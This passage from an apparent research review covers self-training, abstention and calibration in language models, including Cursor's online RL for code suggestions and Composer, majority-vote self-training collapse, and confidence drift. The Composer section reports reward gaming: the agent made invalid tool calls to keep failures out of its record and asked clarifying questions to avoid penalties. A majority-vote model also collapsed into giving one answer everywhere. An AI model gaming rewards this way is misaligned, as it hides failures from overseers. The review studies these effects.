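*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies this harder case, in which the learner never sees the correct answer and gets feedback only on its own output. In each round, the learner randomly picks a rule for when to abstain, then uses the feedback to adjust the probability of picking each rule. It aims to keep the share of wrong answers among those it gives below a chosen limit. This limit alone doesn't prevent needless refusals, since a system that declines every question gives no wrong answers.

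### Deployed systems that learn from their users

Companies have published little about products that retrain on their own logs. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) covers one of them, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day.

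In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0, so the model should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. These scores are proportional to those in the quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold set at 0.25.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would be almost unchanged, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The model may have withheld mostly bad suggestions, or it may have withheld some good ones and made up for them with better suggestions elsewhere. Finding out which would require showing users a random sample of the withheld suggestions.

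The model samples its actions, so training includes some randomness. But if the probability of making a suggestion in some situation falls close to zero, the model will get almost no evidence that users would now accept one. Wang and colleagues found the same difficulty with confidence values that a model rarely states.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a programming agent that Cursor can retrain on users' responses as often as every five hours. Retraining this often keeps the record close to the current model's behaviour. In a comparison on live traffic, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

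The agent also learned to keep its failures out of the record. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Because discarded examples avoided the negative reward for failing a task, training reinforced invalid calls on tasks where the agent was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

A second problem was that part of the reward depended on the agent's edits, so the agent could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. This was harder to remove because clarifying questions were sometimes useful. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. A record of edits alone would have looked better as the agent attempted fewer difficult ones.

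These cases show that selective recording occurs in practice, but the two accounts don't report calibration over successive updates. They also measure users' acceptance and satisfaction, which can differ from correctness.

### Models that mark their own answers

When no checker is available, a model can grade its answers by how often it repeats them. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each mathematics problem 32 times, treated the most common answer as correct, and rewarded every response that gave it. If 20 of the 32 responses give the answer 12 and eight give 15, the 20 are rewarded even when the right answer is 15.

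This helps at first because a model's more frequent answers are more often right. On two training sets, it worked about as well as training on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy on separate tests at first rose as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward, since identical answers always agree. It also makes agreement useless for predicting success, because every answer has the same score.

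*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) provides evidence that wrong labels cause the collapse. The accuracy of the majority-vote labels fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply, and training stayed stable in an experiment that left out the wrong labels. A developer without an answer key can't use this as a remedy, because identifying the wrong labels requires the true answers.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, April 2026) compared true rewards with two self-generated ones, majority vote and self-certainty. Self-certainty rewards a model for concentrating its next-token probabilities on few options. With majority vote, the only model to make lasting gains was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra mathematical pretraining and improved in both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved in science for a while but collapsed after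 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

They also trained models on answer keys with some correct answers replaced by the model's most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse when 50% were wrong. So some models can learn even when many labels are wrong, if the labels stay fixed. Majority-vote labels change with the model, and a wrong answer that becomes more common can become the label for more questions.

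Another experiment by Shafayat and colleagues supports this explanation. They took all the majority votes from the original model before training and never updated them. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with updated votes. Stopping early also worked, and true answers for 1% of the DAPO problems were enough to find a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they chose those problems by how strongly the model's answers agreed, without an answer key.

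A model may do better if it checks its answers instead of counting them. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's verdicts became less accurate at around step 200, as it learned to give answers that it wrongly accepted, but their accuracy then recovered and its solutions continued to improve. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just above 60% to over 80%. Countdown is a favourable case because checking the arithmetic is much easier than finding the solution. The untuned version of the model learned with only one of two verification prompts.

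### Why larger training sets can cause collapse

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by majority vote on sets of different sizes, for 600 steps each. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward rose while the true accuracy of the rewarded answers fell. Nearly all settings across five kinds of self-generated reward eventually led to worse performance, and even the most stable ones collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

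In their theory, if every round of training reached its optimum, each round would multiply the odds of a question's majority answer by the same factor. With a factor of 2, an answer with a probability of 0.60 would rise to 0.75, then 0.86, then 0.92. Actual updates stop short of the optimum, but the model still ends up giving its original majority answer every time.

When He and colleagues trained a model on 25 problems one at a time, using a reward based on its certainty, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong for only three. If questions didn't affect one another, the accuracy of single answers would therefore rise to about that of the original majority vote and then level off. Training wouldn't make the model give the same answer to every question.

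In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), Peize Ding explains the collapse by the parameters that questions share. The model has *N* questions, each with two possible answers. The log-odds of one answer to question *i* are

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*,

where *u*ᵢ affects only that question, *v* affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, *v* could be a general preference for certain numbers or short answers.

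Training averages its updates over all *N* questions, so each *u*ᵢ gets only 1/*N* of the total signal, while *v* gets a contribution from every question. The model therefore settles on answers to individual questions more slowly as *N* grows. A shared preference for one answer grows at a rate that depends on λ² but not on *N*, so with more questions it has more time to grow before the individual answers are settled.

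With three samples per question, the average push toward an answer of probability *p* is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

When confidence in the preferred answer is the same for every question, a small shared preference grows only while *p* is between 0.21 and 0.79. Outside that range, the questions counteract it. In simulations, collapse became likely when λ²*N* ln(*F*max/*F*start) exceeded about 2.6, where *F*max is 0.096, the largest possible push.

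For example, if λ = 0.1 and each question's preferred answer starts with a probability of 0.62, the starting push is about 0.058 and the logarithm is about 0.51, so the formula gives a threshold of roughly 510 questions. The simulated threshold was 536. That is close to the range He and colleagues found only by coincidence, since nobody had measured λ for their language model.

Ding then trained a very small Transformer by majority vote to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. A version designed to have no shared preference never collapsed, but it did once a shared preference was added back. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but forecasts from the network's initial state were unreliable for individual cases. They ranked runs by risk fairly well (AUROC 0.87) but predicted far too few collapses. In one setting where the theory predicted almost no risk, 17 of 42 runs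 collapsed.

A bonus for varying its answers across questions stopped the network from giving the same answer every time, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers followed another pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who watched only for identical answers would have missed this failure.

Models can also improve at first and then decline when there is no reward to exploit. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, proved that this can happen in linear regression when each new model learns from the previous one's predictions. Each round removes noise but loses some of the true signal. In one case they studied, with twice as many parameters as examples and a signal direction 25 times stronger than the others, each round halves the error inherited from the original noise and shrinks the signal by about 4%. The first few rounds therefore help, but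 later ones remove little noise and keep shrinking the signal.

### Confidence over rounds of self-training

A model's confidence can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 factual questions and then fine-tuned it on its own answers, right or wrong. They repeated this for five rounds and tested each version on the same 600 multiple-choice questions.

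Overall accuracy fell only from 0.573 to 0.567, and AUROC from 0.711 to 0.704. But on the fifth of the questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or from about 104 right answers out of 120 to 96. This drop matters for a system that gives only its most confident answers, and neither overall accuracy nor AUROC would have shown it.

The original model was very overconfident, and its average confidence of 0.963 had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated it first by dividing its log-probabilities by a constant called the temperature. After five rounds, using the same temperature, average confidence was 0.049 above accuracy.

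Self-training doesn't have to make a model more confident. If a model samples answer *y* with probability *p*(*y*), the average training update is

Σ *p*(*y*)∇ln *p*(*y*) = ∇Σ *p*(*y*) = 0,

because the probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B a probability of 0.3. Training on A raises the log-odds of A in proportion to 0.3, and training on B lowers them in proportion to 0.7. A appears 70% of the time, so the average change is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

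The usual procedure departs from this in two ways. First, many systems use top-*p* sampling, which leaves out unlikely tokens. With the common setting of 0.95, a token with a probability of 0.96 is always chosen. The alternatives are never sampled, so nothing balances the update toward that token. The effect reinforces itself: 73% of the model's tokens were this predictable at the start, and 90% were after five rounds.

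The other departure is that Sumit and colleagues sampled one answer per question and trained on it twice. By the second pass, the model has already moved toward that answer, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from the current model. Repeated training can turn a chance choice between A and B into a firm preference for whichever was sampled.

They measured the effect by the entropy of the model's answers, which is lower when the model is more certain. With the usual procedure, entropy fell by about 20% per round. Keeping unlikely tokens when sampling reduced the fall to 14%, and training on each answer only once reduced it to 6%. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, although they ran that version only once. The model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions still drifted, this time to 0.073 below accuracy, so stable entropy on training answers doesn't guarantee stable calibration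 elsewhere.

Other changes to the training affected ranking and calibration differently. The last column of the table shows ECE after a new temperature adjustment that used no labels.

| Training | AUROC after five rounds | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE, original temperature | ECE, new temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual procedure | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass over each answer | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
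| Reward for higher entropy | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Less weight on confident tokens | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two full samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
| Half the answers from the answer key | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Giving less weight to confident tokens improved the ranking but made the model underconfident. The new temperature corrected most of this underconfidence. With three runs per method, Sumit and colleagues couldn't tell whether the better ranking came from the weighting or from weaker training.

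The new temperature was the value at which the model's average entropy on unlabelled questions matched that of the calibrated original. In all but one version of the training, this gave an ECE within 0.010 of the ECE from refitting the temperature on labels. The method probably worked because accuracy hardly changed. If training had raised accuracy from 57% to 80%, matching the original entropy would have kept the model's confidence too low, and detecting this would have required new outcome labels.

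Using confidence to choose the training data made the drift worse. When the model trained on the more confident half of its answers, its confidence ended 0.046 above accuracy, compared with 0.003 below when it trained on a random half. Sumit and colleagues ran this test only once, but the direction of the effect fits their explanation, since the most confident answers have the lowest entropy. A developer who uses a success predictor to filter training data could have the same problem.

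Experiments with small models can isolate these mechanisms but can't show how strong they are in a large deployed system. Sumit and colleagues compared the training methods on a single small model, and repeated only the recalibration test on a model with 8 billion parameters. Accuracy never fell in their runs, so they couldn't tell whether worsening calibration gives early warning of a collapse. Their model also had no outcome labels to learn from, while a deployed system may improve by learning from user feedback or tests as its confidence drifts. None of these experiments retrained a success predictor for several rounds on a record that its own predictions had filtered, so they don't measure how many answerable questions such a system would eventually decline.
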